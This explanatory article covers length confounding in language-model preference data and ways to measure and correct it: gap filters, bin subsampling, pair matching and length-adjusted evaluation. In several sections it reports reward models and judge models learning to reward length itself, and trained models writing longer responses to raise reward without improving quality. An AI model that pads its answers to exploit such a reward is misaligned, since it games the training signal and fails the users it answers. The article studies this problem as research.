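# Length confounding in preference data and reweighting methods to correct it

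## Preference pairs and why chosen responses are often longer

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with the better one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of these pairs and train language models on them to produce more of the kind of answer people want, usually after the model has learned to write fluently and follow instructions. In many datasets, the chosen response is longer more often than not. Length then acts as a confounder, a variable that creates an association between two things by influencing both. Judges find more to like in a longer response, which also differs from a shorter one in nearly every other property one could measure.

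For example, an annotator might compare two responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" One reads "The starch in it slowly crystallises." The other reads "The starch in it slowly crystallises, which makes the crumb firm. A fridge speeds this up, so freeze bread you want to keep." The annotator picks the second. The length gap, which is the length of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, is 17 words. Researchers mostly measure length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The annotator may have liked the advice about freezing, or the fuller answer may just have looked more serious, but the pair records only which response was chosen.

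### Who picks the winner

People supply many of the labels. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed study of length in this kind of training, used 19,600 examples labelled by human annotators and 100,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where upvote counts decided the label. *compar:IA* (2026) describes data from a public site run by the French government, where visitors vote between the answers of two models.

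Human comparison is slow, so developers often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores the responses. For Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, GPT-4o scored the responses to 271,000 prompts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that this scoring cost about $10,000. They instead built pairs without a person or a judge model reading the responses. A small model and an even smaller one from the same family answered every prompt, and the larger model's response was always labeled as chosen. This rule mislabels some pairs, since the smaller model sometimes gives the better answer, yet a model trained this way matched Tülu 3 on a suite of eleven benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI used both methods for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes mixing pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter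 model's response is always chosen over a 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

### From pairs to scores

Training needs a way to turn verdicts into numbers, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each response a score r and makes the probability that A beats B depend only on the difference between the scores:

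$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities.

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference pairs to produce these scores, usually by starting from a language model and having it output a single number. The training loss, in the form that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, give it, is

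$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\big]$$

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and the average runs over all pairs. The loss falls when the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Quality appears nowhere in the expression, so any property of the text that helps to separate chosen from rejected will lower the loss. Developers then use the finished reward model as the target for reinforcement learning, in which the language model tries out responses and shifts towards those with high scores.

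Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and keeps the loss. It replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the probability the model being trained gives the response, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a scaling constant. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so it has more terms for a longer response. For this reason, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that divides each response's term by its number of tokens.

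### Where the extra length comes from

The longer response often has more content. The bread answer with the freezer advice, for example, is longer because of that advice. Geng and colleagues read through pairs from their own data and found some where the larger model gave more detail on a factual question, and others where it worked through a problem step by step while the smaller model gave only an answer. Singhal and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of length, concede that it may be legitimate to optimise for, because longer output may be more informative.

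Length and substance can overlap almost completely. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of assessing quality, the researchers created outputs of higher and lower quality for human judges to compare. The better output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the judges picked the better output 66.9% of the time. No analysis of those verdicts could show whether the judges were responding to quality or to length. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated outputs to reverse which one was longer and collected new verdicts from the same annotators. The paper acknowledges that this does not settle the question, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating a text until it reaches a target word count may change its quality in other ways.

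Annotators and judge models may also favour length for its own sake. Zhao and colleagues state that human raters do. *compar:IA* lists it only as a risk, since some visitors may vote without reading both answers and go by length, tone or formatting. Good evidence of a preference for length itself is harder to get than these remarks suggest. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studies language models as judges of medical answers. It finds that doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking improvement of 1.31 places on one set of questions and up to 3 places on a set of simulated conversations. The study compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and controls for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. It does not control for content, though, and an answer twice as long may well cover more of what a doctor needs.

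*DeepRepoQA* (2026) compares judge models' scores with human scores for the same answers to questions about code repositories, so useful material should raise both. The difference, model scores minus human scores, still rises with length, but the correlation is only 0.179, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. This small effect measures only how much more judge models favor length than people do, since any preference they share would cancel out. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer than the losing answers, often without being better on the criteria that bear on patient safety, which mattered most. The extra words may still have improved something else, such as clarity.

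The remaining source of the length gap is the way some pairs are built, without anyone judging the responses. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any difference in how much the two models write carries over into the pairs. The Olmo 3 developers observed that larger models write longer responses, so always choosing the larger model's response makes the chosen responses longer on average.

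Curci and colleagues work out how much such a habit gives away. Pick any yes-or-no property of a response, for instance "runs to more than 300 tokens". Let p_c be the share of the first model's responses that have the property and p_r the share of the second model's. Now guess that the response with the property is the chosen one, and toss a coin when both or neither have it. The guess is right with probability

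$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_c - p_r)$$

If 70% of the larger model's responses pass 300 tokens and 30% of the smaller model's do, then picking the response that passes 300 tokens, and choosing at random when both or neither do, identifies the larger model's response 70% of the time. This accuracy is ½ plus half the difference between the two models' rates. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently of each other, but the formula holds without that assumption. Each guess scores 1, ½ or 0, which is ½ plus half the difference between the pair's two yes-or-no values, and the average of those differences is the difference between the two rates. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not change the accuracy. Drawing responses from many models lowers it, because the wordier model's response is then sometimes the rejected one. This does not help if stronger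 models tend to write more across the whole pool, a case that Curci and colleagues leave open.

The larger model does not always write the longer response. In one study, it did so in over four-fifths of the pairs from one family of models but in slightly under half of those from another. In Geng and colleagues' data, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. They suspect that the very small models sometimes got stuck and repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Curci and colleagues removed responses that had hit the limit, which would hide any such effect. The direction of the length gap therefore depends on the particular models and even on how the data are cleaned, so it has to be measured.

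### What a reward model gains by scoring length

Suppose the longer response wins 69% of the time. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that every pair has one response of 100 tokens and one of 200. A reward model that gives every response the same score has the loss in the first line below. A reward model that ignores the words and gives every 200-token response 0.80 points more, which is ln(0.69/0.31) and the best lead it could choose, has the loss in the second:

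$$-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$$

$$-0.69 \ln 0.69 - 0.31 \ln 0.31 = 0.619$$

The loss drops by 11%, and the model now predicts the verdict correctly in 69% of pairs. Testing on new pairs from the same source will not reveal that the model relies on length, because those pairs have the same length imbalance. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can raise its overall accuracy on their test data by doing well on the pairs where the chosen response is longer, which make up 58% of the total.

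The argument also holds for real data, where lengths vary. Suppose the score is k times the length. At k = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to k is minus half the average length gap (chosen minus rejected), so if chosen responses are longer on average, a small positive k lowers the loss. Training reduces the loss in small steps and will therefore make k positive unless something else in the text already accounts for the same preferences.

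Experiments by Singhal and colleagues suggest that a reward model can rely heavily on length even when the length imbalance in its training data is mild, though the experiments used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. In their human-labelled data, the longer response won only 55.7% of pairs, but among eight responses to the same prompt, the reward model's score had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. When they tracked individual pairs through training, the model scored the two responses about equally in most pairs, and its strong predictions, including wrong ones, mostly followed length. They interpret this as a sign that length is easier to learn than most of what makes an answer good.

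### Activations and features

A researcher can also examine a model's activations while it processes the two responses. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token and revises at each layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to express each list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called an SAE feature. A feature is active on few tokens, and researchers can often guess what it responds to, such as legal language, an apology, or the start of a numbered list, by reading the passages where it is active.

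A model's activations can show a bias towards length well before it gives any output. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about images, using 200 questions with a short correct option and a long wrong one, and decoded a provisional answer from the activations at each layer. Early layers showed no systematic bias. From layer 14 on, the long wrong option was ahead on average, though the model's answer typically became final only at layer 24. This is only a hint about length bias in whole responses, because the test concerned the length of options in a question.

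### Two uses that length confounding harms

People use preference pairs in two ways, and an imbalance in length damages both. The more obvious use is training. *Olmo 3* describes how models learn the length bias along with the intended signal of quality and then write much longer responses, which helps on reasoning tasks but is a nuisance in ordinary conversation. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after reinforcement learning by length and measured the improvement in reward within each group. On the human-labelled data, 2% of the improvement remained, and the rest came from the shift to longer responses. On the Stack Exchange data, about half remained. The damage therefore varies a great deal with the data, but a developer who watched only the rising reward could not have told the two cases apart.

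Preference pairs are also used to find out what annotators prefer. A researcher might run a model over all the chosen and rejected responses, average each SAE feature over each set, and report the features that differ most as a description of what annotators want. If the chosen responses are longer, the list fills up with features that are common in long responses. Summing a feature's activity over the tokens of a response directly favours the longer one. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that advantage but leaves another, because the end of a long answer contains different material from its beginning, such as examples, exceptions, caveats and offers of further help. A feature for caveats could then rank near the top even if no annotator cared about caveats, because short answers end before any caveats appear.

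## Measuring the length imbalance and deciding whether to remove it

A researcher has to measure the length imbalance before correcting for it. The measurements take minutes, but they can give conflicting results, and none of them shows whether the imbalance is an error.

### What to count

Length is usually measured in tokens. A correction to activations should use tokens too, because each token has its own activations. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces, so the same response may have different counts under two models. Word counts are closer to what an annotator notices. Character counts need no tokenizer and suit languages written without spaces. If the measured imbalance changes with the unit, the responses probably differ in something besides length, such as how much code they contain.

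The researcher also has to decide which text to count. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of replies from an AI assistant. Chosen responses averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, with medians of 739 and 716. The paper's sample entries contain whole conversations in which only the last reply differs, so these averages probably include earlier turns that both sides share. Shared text doesn't change the average gap of 16 characters, or 2.87 words, but it makes the gap smaller as a percentage of the text counted. The gap is under 2% of 940 characters, but would be 8% of a 200-character final reply.

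### The length gap and the share of longer winners

An average length gap can come from small gaps in most pairs or very large gaps in a few, so it helps to plot the whole distribution. In HH-RLHF, most gaps are close to zero, with long tails on both sides. The share of pairs in which the longer response won is less sensitive to the tails because every pair counts equally. Zhao and colleagues report that the longer response won in 58% of about 5,000 HH-RLHF test pairs. The sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the imbalance is real and not caused by a few extreme pairs. Pairs of equal length should be counted separately.

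Length differences and ratios can also lead to different conclusions. A gap of 50 tokens is large between responses of 60 and 110 tokens but trivial between 1,000 and 1,050. The log ratio of the lengths treats 50 against 100 tokens the same as 500 against 1,000. Neither scale is right at every length. For example, when Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to a reward model's scores, the scores rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened.

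In *JudgmentBench*, the output intended to be better was longer in 99.3% of 1,530 comparisons, which puts it at the other extreme from HH-RLHF. The outputs are legal documents that a language model wrote under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate, and practicing lawyers judged them. If a developer used the intended quality as the label, the longer output would lose in only about 11 pairs. With the lawyers' votes as labels, the longer output won only about 67% of pairs, even though the texts were the same. A researcher who changes the source of the labels therefore has to measure the imbalance again.

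### The standardized mean difference

The standardized mean difference divides the average gap by the ordinary spread of lengths, which allows comparisons between datasets:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\ell}_c - \bar{\ell}_r}{\sqrt{(s_c^2 + s_r^2)/2}}$$

The numerator is the mean length of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones, and s_c and s_r are the standard deviations of the chosen and rejected lengths. Statisticians who compare groups of patients often consider the groups balanced if this value is between −0.1 and 0.1.

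Oprea and Bâra don't report standard deviations for length, but their means and medians give a lower bound on them. A mean is never more than one standard deviation from the median, so the standard deviations must be at least 217 characters for chosen responses and 224 for rejected ones. Therefore, d is at most 0.07, and HH-RLHF is balanced by the usual rule.

This is hard to square with a share of 58% until one remembers that the responses come in pairs. Two replies to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths, and any shared conversation in the count makes them more similar still. Dividing the average gap by the standard deviation of the gap gives a paired version of the measure. If the two groups have equal spread and the lengths within a pair have correlation ρ, then

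$$d_{\text{pair}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With d = 0.05 and ρ = 0.97, the paired value is 0.20. If the gaps are normally distributed, the longer response then wins 58% of pairs. These inputs are invented, but they show how a dataset can pass the usual test and still have a clear imbalance within its pairs, which are what a reward model learns from.

The unpaired d is more useful for comparing average activations. If a feature's activation rises linearly with length, with correlation r, the length imbalance alone produces a standardized difference of r × d in that feature. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.07, the difference is 0.035, which is small but would still be statistically significant in a dataset of this size.

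### Predicting the winner from length alone

The simplest length-only classifier predicts that the longer response wins. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the longer response wins, plus half the share of pairs with equal lengths. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, can do better if annotators like longer answers only up to a point. The researcher fits it on some prompts, using the length gap, the log of the length ratio and perhaps their squares as inputs, and tests it on others. Entering each pair in both orders, as *Preferred, Not Safer* does in its own regressions, prevents the classifier from learning from response order. Accuracy near 50% on new prompts means that these inputs barely help predict the winner.

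*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used a regression of this kind to adjust the results of a comparison between models. Its only input was the ratio of the two summaries' lengths in characters. Summaries from a model trained on human preferences averaged 161 characters, compared with 132 for a model without that training, and people preferred the first model's summaries 73% of the time. The adjustment lowered this to 61%. The paper calls the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference.

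A length-only baseline is just as informative after training. Singhal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a reward based only on length, and it reproduced most of the improvement that an ordinary reward model gave. The corresponding check for a reward model is to report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. Always picking the longer response scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. One standard reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained scored 80.7% on the first group and 56.9% on the second. Another scored 80.9% and 47.6%, so it was below chance when the chosen response was shorter.

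### Repeating the measurements by source and prompt type

Opposite length imbalances in different parts of a dataset can cancel out in the overall measures. Suppose half the prompts ask for advice, and the longer response wins 65% of those pairs. The other half are dangerous requests, where a short refusal is usually best and the longer response wins only 35%. Across the whole dataset, the longer response wins exactly half the time, and d may be zero. A reward model can still learn to favor long advice and short refusals because its input includes the prompt. A researcher should therefore compute every measure separately for each source of pairs and each type of prompt, and include prompt type alongside length in the logistic regression.

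Real effects of length vary in this way, though the known cases differ more in size than in direction. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places in rank in simulated two-turn conversations, and the gain peaked at 3 places at six turns. The effect may also depend on whether people read or hear the responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), both readers and listeners rated longer responses higher, but the coefficient for length was 4.92 for readers and 3.52 for listeners. With 94 participants, the interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

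Judges can also differ in their preference for longer outputs. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a hierarchical regression that estimates both the average preference and each automated judge's own. It includes a term for the two models that wrote the outputs, so a stronger model that happens to write more does not by itself count as evidence of length bias. The hierarchical form helps when some judges have labeled few pairs, because it pulls their uncertain estimates towards the average.

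### What equal lengths hold fixed

A large length imbalance can arise without anyone preferring responses for their length. Whether to remove it depends on why length and the label are associated. The causal diagrams below show the possible assumptions about this, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect. "Activation summary" means any quantity the researcher computes from a model's internals, such as the average activity of one SAE feature over a response.

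Length may be a confounder:

```
label  <---  length  --->  activation summary
```

For example, if annotators reward length for its own sake, the feature for caveats appears more in chosen responses only because long answers have room for caveats. Comparing responses of equal length removes this false association. Most people who correct for length have this case in mind.

Length may also be a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another:

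```
information  --->  length  --->  label
     |                             ^
     +-----------------------------+
```

Adding facts makes a response longer, and longer responses tend to win. Suppose each extra fact raises the log-odds of winning by 0.5, of which 0.4 comes through the added length and 0.1 comes directly. A researcher who compares responses of equal length will see only the 0.1, which is a correct estimate of the direct effect, and will wrongly conclude that facts hardly affect which response wins. Whether the 0.4 is an error depends on why length helped. A developer may want to remove it if annotators simply assumed that longer answers were better. But if the facts needed the extra length to be understood, removing the 0.4 discards part of what made the response better.

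In the remaining case, length is a common effect of information and padding:

```
information  --->  length  <---  padding
     |
     +--->  label
```

Suppose every response has either 50 or 100 tokens of information and, independently, either 50 or 100 tokens of padding, such as pleasantries and restatements of the question. The annotator always picks the response with more information and ignores everything else. Among pairs with a winner, chosen and rejected responses have the same amount of padding on average. The longer response wins in 75% of these pairs, and the two responses are equally long in the rest. The length imbalance is very large (d = 2.0), even though the annotator ignores length.

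If we keep only the pairs of equal length, the chosen response has 100 tokens of information and 50 of padding, and the rejected one has 50 of information and 100 of padding. A feature for pleasantries will then look like something annotators dislike, even though they ignored it. Matching creates this association because two responses of equal length can differ in information only if they differ in padding by the same amount in the opposite direction. Length is a common effect of information and padding, which statisticians call a collider, and they call this distortion collider bias.

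Real pairs probably contain all these arrows at once. The imbalance measures cannot separate them, even with a larger sample. Changing a response's length and asking for a new verdict gives more information.

### Reversing which output is longer

For the follow-up experiment in *JudgmentBench*, the researchers kept each excellent output and regenerated the weaker one with a target length that reversed the original gap. If the excellent output had 1,400 words and the good one 1,000, the target was 1,800. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs, each of which they had seen before with the original weaker output.

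The researchers analyzed the results with a simple model. Let Q be the part of the excellent output's advantage that has nothing to do with length, and L the part associated with being longer. If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L, then

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two win rates is L. Their average, minus 0.5, is Q.

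| Excellent output compared with | Judgments | Win rate before | Win rate after | L (points) | Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Both together | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 7.0 |

About 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length. At equal length, the excellent output would win 57.0% of the time. The uncertainty is large, since the 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points and does not account for correlation between judgments on the same task.

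*JudgmentBench* does not present L as a measure of length bias, since the extra length may carry useful analysis and regeneration may alter quality. Suppose the new version also improved in substance, and this lowered the excellent output's win rate by a further g points. The formulas would then overestimate L by g/2 and underestimate Q by g/2. If g were 10 points, the true values would be L = 8.3 and Q = 12.0, and length would account for 41% of the original advantage. If the extra words instead made the new version worse by the same amount, length would account for 90%. Even the true L may not be a bias, since it could include the effect of useful material that made the excellent output longer.

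When the researchers sorted the original comparisons by the gap in word count, the better-built output won 64.0% of the quarter with the smallest gaps and 65.7% of the quarter with the largest, with slightly higher rates in the two middle quarters. They found no evidence that a larger gap helped the longer output more. The lawyers may have responded to which output was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was. If so, a correction that shrinks the gaps but leaves the same output longer would remove little of the effect.

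### Separating information from length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) instead assume that judged quality is the sum of desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the response is given the prompt. They claim that length affects verdicts mainly through information mass, which would make information mass largely a mediator.

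The experiments used GPT-4 both to write the responses and to judge them. Asking for a more detailed response raised the win rate against an ordinary one to 65.8%, and asking for a concise response lowered it to 16.0%. A response repeated three times was longer but contained no new information, and it won less than half the time. Responses padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. If GPT-4 had simply rewarded length, both the repeated and the padded responses should have done well.

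This is decent evidence against the simplest account of length bias, but it does not establish the decomposition. A response repeated three times has an obvious defect, and the penalty for that could easily outweigh a bonus for length. The request for detail may also have improved the answers in ways other than adding information. Hu and colleagues also explain the same ranking in two ways, although the scores don't favor either explanation. They attribute it to the value of information when GPT-4 prefers detailed responses to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones, but to length bias when ten reward models score the responses in the same order.

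The disagreement matters for benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has a judge model compare answers with reference answers, then corrects for length by regression. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) explains that the benchmark fits a model that predicts preferences partly from length, then predicts them again without the length term. When Hu and colleagues collected human verdicts on the same comparisons, people preferred the concise answers only 10.8% of the time, while the corrected score was 35.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable and propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length. But if people share the bias toward length, a correction that removes it should produce scores that differ from their verdicts. The 24-point gap counts against the correction only if people were right to prefer the longer answers, which is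 disputed.

### When to leave length alone

The best reason to leave the imbalance in place is that users often want more detail. Zhao and colleagues, who built a method for removing length bias, say it is an open question whether human preferences are independent of length. People tend to rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer. If a prompt asks for a detailed history of a town, a response is long partly because it follows the instruction. *JudgmentBench* gives a similar reason for legal work, where quality often depends on edge cases and careful reasoning that take space to explain. Equalizing lengths in such data would teach a reward model to undervalue thoroughness.

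This argument depends on the prompt. Hu and colleagues describe a question about whether a tweet was offensive, for which GPT-4 picked a long, redundant answer and people picked the shorter one. Medicine is a harder case, because completeness matters but so does every error. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians gave failing marks for accuracy to 24% of shorter responses and 50% of longer ones. Harder questions may have drawn longer responses, which would explain part of the difference. Still, it would be rash to leave the length imbalance in medical data on the assumption that longer answers are more reliable.

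The same study shows how much a result can depend on which features a researcher calls superficial. It groups response length with clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness as surface features, and finds that they predict preferences slightly better than ratings of accuracy and harmlessness do. The scores are 0.588 and 0.551 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance, and all the features together reach 0.731. The separate scores add up to far more than the joint score, so the two groups must largely predict the same preferences. Completeness is also an odd choice of surface feature for medical advice. If it were counted as substance, some of the apparent preference for surface features would become a preference for better answers.

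A researcher should therefore write down the question before correcting for length, by filling in the blank in this sentence: "Among responses to the same prompt with equal ____, how do chosen responses differ from rejected ones?" If nothing is held equal, the answer covers all the differences between chosen and rejected responses, including length. If length is held equal, the answer leaves out any benefit that information had by making the response longer. To find out whether annotators reward length for its own sake, the researcher has to hold information equal, which equalizing token counts cannot do.

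## Balancing by selecting, matching or rewriting pairs

The easiest way to remove a length imbalance is to leave some pairs out. Filtering on the length gap takes one line of code. Subsampling and matching take more care but balance the data better. Writing new responses takes the most work, and it can introduce differences that the original pairs didn't have.

### Limiting the length gap

A gap filter keeps a pair only if its two responses differ in length by less than some limit. *Olmo 3* describes using a 100-token limit on Dolci Instruct DPO, the preference data for the version of the model that answers without a long reasoning phase. The limit applied to the chat and multi-turn parts of the data but not to subjects such as math. Before filtering, the responses differed by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model had judged, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of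 the pairs built from a large and a small model.

To choose the limit, the developers built datasets with several cutoffs, trained on each, and kept the best checkpoint from each run. They then picked the final model by comparing benchmark scores with response length and by reading its replies. The 100-token limit therefore suits one model and one mix of prompts, and another project would have to repeat the search.

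The limit on "the length difference" in *Olmo 3* could mean either of two filters. One drops every pair with a large length gap, whichever response is longer. The other drops only pairs in which the chosen response is much longer. The invented dataset below shows how much their results can differ.

| Chosen length minus rejected length | All pairs | Limit in both directions | Limit on longer chosen responses only |
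|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 tokens | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 100 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| −100 to −1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Below −100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Share won by the longer response | 72.5% | 60% | 45% |

If the gaps average 50 tokens in the two middle rows and 400 in the outer two, the average length gap before filtering is 154 tokens. The two-sided limit reduces it to 10, but the longer response still wins 60% of the remaining pairs because the filter depends only on the size of the gap, not its sign. A reward model can learn from the sign alone, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have done. The one-sided limit overcorrects, leaving chosen responses about 92 tokens shorter than rejected ones on average.

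A researcher could tighten the limit until the remaining gaps are too small for anyone to notice, but few pairs would survive. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* provides counts for a set of 3,200 pairs. The two responses differed by less than 10 words in only 223 of them, so a 10-word limit would discard 93% of the data. In the other pairs, the chosen response was longer in 1,894 and shorter in 1,083. Randomly dropping 811 of the 1,894 would make these two counts equal and discard only 25% of the data.

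A filter may remove the most useful pairs. The Olmo 3 developers had GPT-4.1 judge responses that came mostly from strong models. Training on the resulting pairs gave an average benchmark score of 55.4, no better than their older data. Adding responses from weaker models raised the score to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. They concluded that the two responses in a pair have to differ clearly in quality. If the weak responses are also the short ones, a limit on the length gap removes many of the pairs that differ most in quality.

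### Subsampling within bins

Subsampling makes the longer response equally likely to be chosen or rejected, and it can keep pairs with large length gaps. Singhal and colleagues sorted pairs by length gap into bins of 10 tokens. Within each bin, they counted the pairs in which the chosen response was longer and those in which it was shorter, then randomly discarded pairs from the larger group until the two were equal. For example, if the longer response was chosen in 240 pairs with a gap of 20 to 29 tokens and rejected in 160, they would drop 80 of the 240.

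If n₊ is the number of pairs in a bin that the longer response won and n₋ the number it lost, the bin keeps

$$2\min(n_+, n_-)$$

pairs. The loss is modest when the imbalance is mild. In the human-labelled data that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer response won 55.7% of pairs, so subsampling could keep up to 88.6% of them. The Stack Exchange data could keep up to 80.8%. Their remaining dataset, RLCD, contains 40,000 pairs in which a model wrote the rejected response under an instruction such as to be unhelpful. The longer response won 63.1% of those, which puts the ceiling at 73.8%. These ceilings, which ignore ties, are exact if the longer response wins more often in every bin. Wherever a bin leans the other way, subsampling has to discard pairs there too.

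After subsampling, the length gap alone can't predict the winner, apart from small differences within a bin. This is a much stronger result than an average gap of zero. But a model trained on the balanced pairs may still rely on length, and on RLCD the reward model's scores continued to follow length closely.

The main choice is how wide to make the bins. A bin that covers gaps from 1 to 100 tokens may contain longer winners that lead by 60 tokens on average and longer losers that lead by 40. Keeping equal numbers of each still leaves the chosen response 10 tokens longer on average. Narrow bins avoid this but contain few pairs when the gap is large. If only three pairs have a gap of 400 to 409 tokens and the longer response won all three, the researcher has to discard them all. A sensible compromise is to use narrow bins for small gaps and wider ones for large gaps, then measure the imbalance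 again. Because the subsampling is random, the researcher should also repeat it with different seeds and check that the results hold.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a cruder version with two groups. One contains pairs whose chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, and the other contains the rest. They balance only the data for small reward models, each of which learns one aspect of quality and then helps to select pairs for the main training run. If f₊ and f₋ are the original shares of the two groups, they draw the first group with the share

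$$\hat f_+ = \frac{e^{f_+/\tau}}{e^{f_+/\tau} + e^{f_-/\tau}}$$

where τ is a setting called the temperature. If the first group starts at 70%, a temperature of 1 brings it to 60%, and a very high temperature brings it close to 50%. A low temperature makes matters worse. Below about 0.47, the formula returns a share above the original 70%, so anyone who copies this method should calculate the new share before sampling.

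Even when the chosen response is longer in exactly half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the average length gap can be large. If chosen responses are 150 tokens longer on average in the first half and 60 tokens shorter in the second, they are still 45 tokens longer overall. In addition to sampling, Zhang and colleagues add a term for the length gap to the reward model's loss.

### Matching pairs on both lengths

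Balancing the length gap treats a pair of 500 and 480 tokens like a pair of 100 and 80, although 20 tokens matter much more between short responses. The problem is worse for comparisons of activations. Suppose that in one pair the chosen response has 500 tokens and the rejected one 480, while in another the chosen response has 80 and the rejected one 100. The gaps cancel, and both sides average 290 tokens. But if a feature for caveats becomes active in any response longer than 90 tokens, it is active in one of the two chosen responses and in both rejected ones. In a dataset of such pairs, annotators would appear to dislike caveats, although length alone produced the difference.

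Matching on both lengths prevents this. It combines preference pairs from different prompts as follows:

1. Divide the pairs into those that the longer response won and those that it lost. Set ties aside, since they are already balanced.
2. Describe each pair by two numbers, the length of its longer response and the length of its shorter one.
3. For each pair in the smaller group, find the unused pair in the other group with the closest two numbers.
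4. Accept the match only if both numbers agree within a caliper, which is a maximum permitted difference.
5. Discard every pair that has no match.

A pair with a chosen response of 500 tokens and a rejected one of 480 might match a pair with a chosen response of 478 tokens and a rejected one of 505. Every chosen response then has a rejected counterpart of about the same length, so chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same distribution of lengths as well as the same average. A feature that depends on length alone can't separate them, even if it appears only above some length.

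The caliper can be a number of tokens or a percentage. With a caliper of 20 tokens on each length, the average length gap in the matched data can't exceed 20 tokens. A percentage suits data with a wide range of lengths, since a 5% caliper allows 25 tokens at a length of 500 and 5 tokens at a length of 100. A tighter caliper leaves less imbalance but discards more pairs. Chosen responses still tend to be longer on average after matching, because the longer winners often have slightly larger gaps than the longer losers they are matched with, so the researcher should measure the imbalance again.

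The order of matching also matters, since an early pair can take the only good match for a later one. Starting with the pairs that have the fewest candidates helps. Matching only within the same type of prompt is also wise. Otherwise, the procedure may match a pair where long advice won with one where a long reply to a dangerous request lost, and the comparison would then be partly between advice and refusals.

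Matching can't help where the longer response always wins. In the earlier example of an annotator who ignores padding, matching and subsampling would keep only the pairs of equal length, and among those pairs collider bias makes padding look harmful. If most longer winners have no match, the data can't show what annotators prefer when length is held equal, and a looser caliper would only hide this problem. Where the longer response sometimes loses, weighting the pairs is an alternative to discarding them.

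### References of similar length in evaluation

The AdapAlpaca benchmark, which Hu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to correcting scores by regression, also compares responses of similar length. The original AlpacaEval has one reference answer for each of its 805 prompts, however long the tested model's answer is. For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five references per prompt, one in each 200-word interval from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge model then compares the tested model's answer with the reference in the same length interval.

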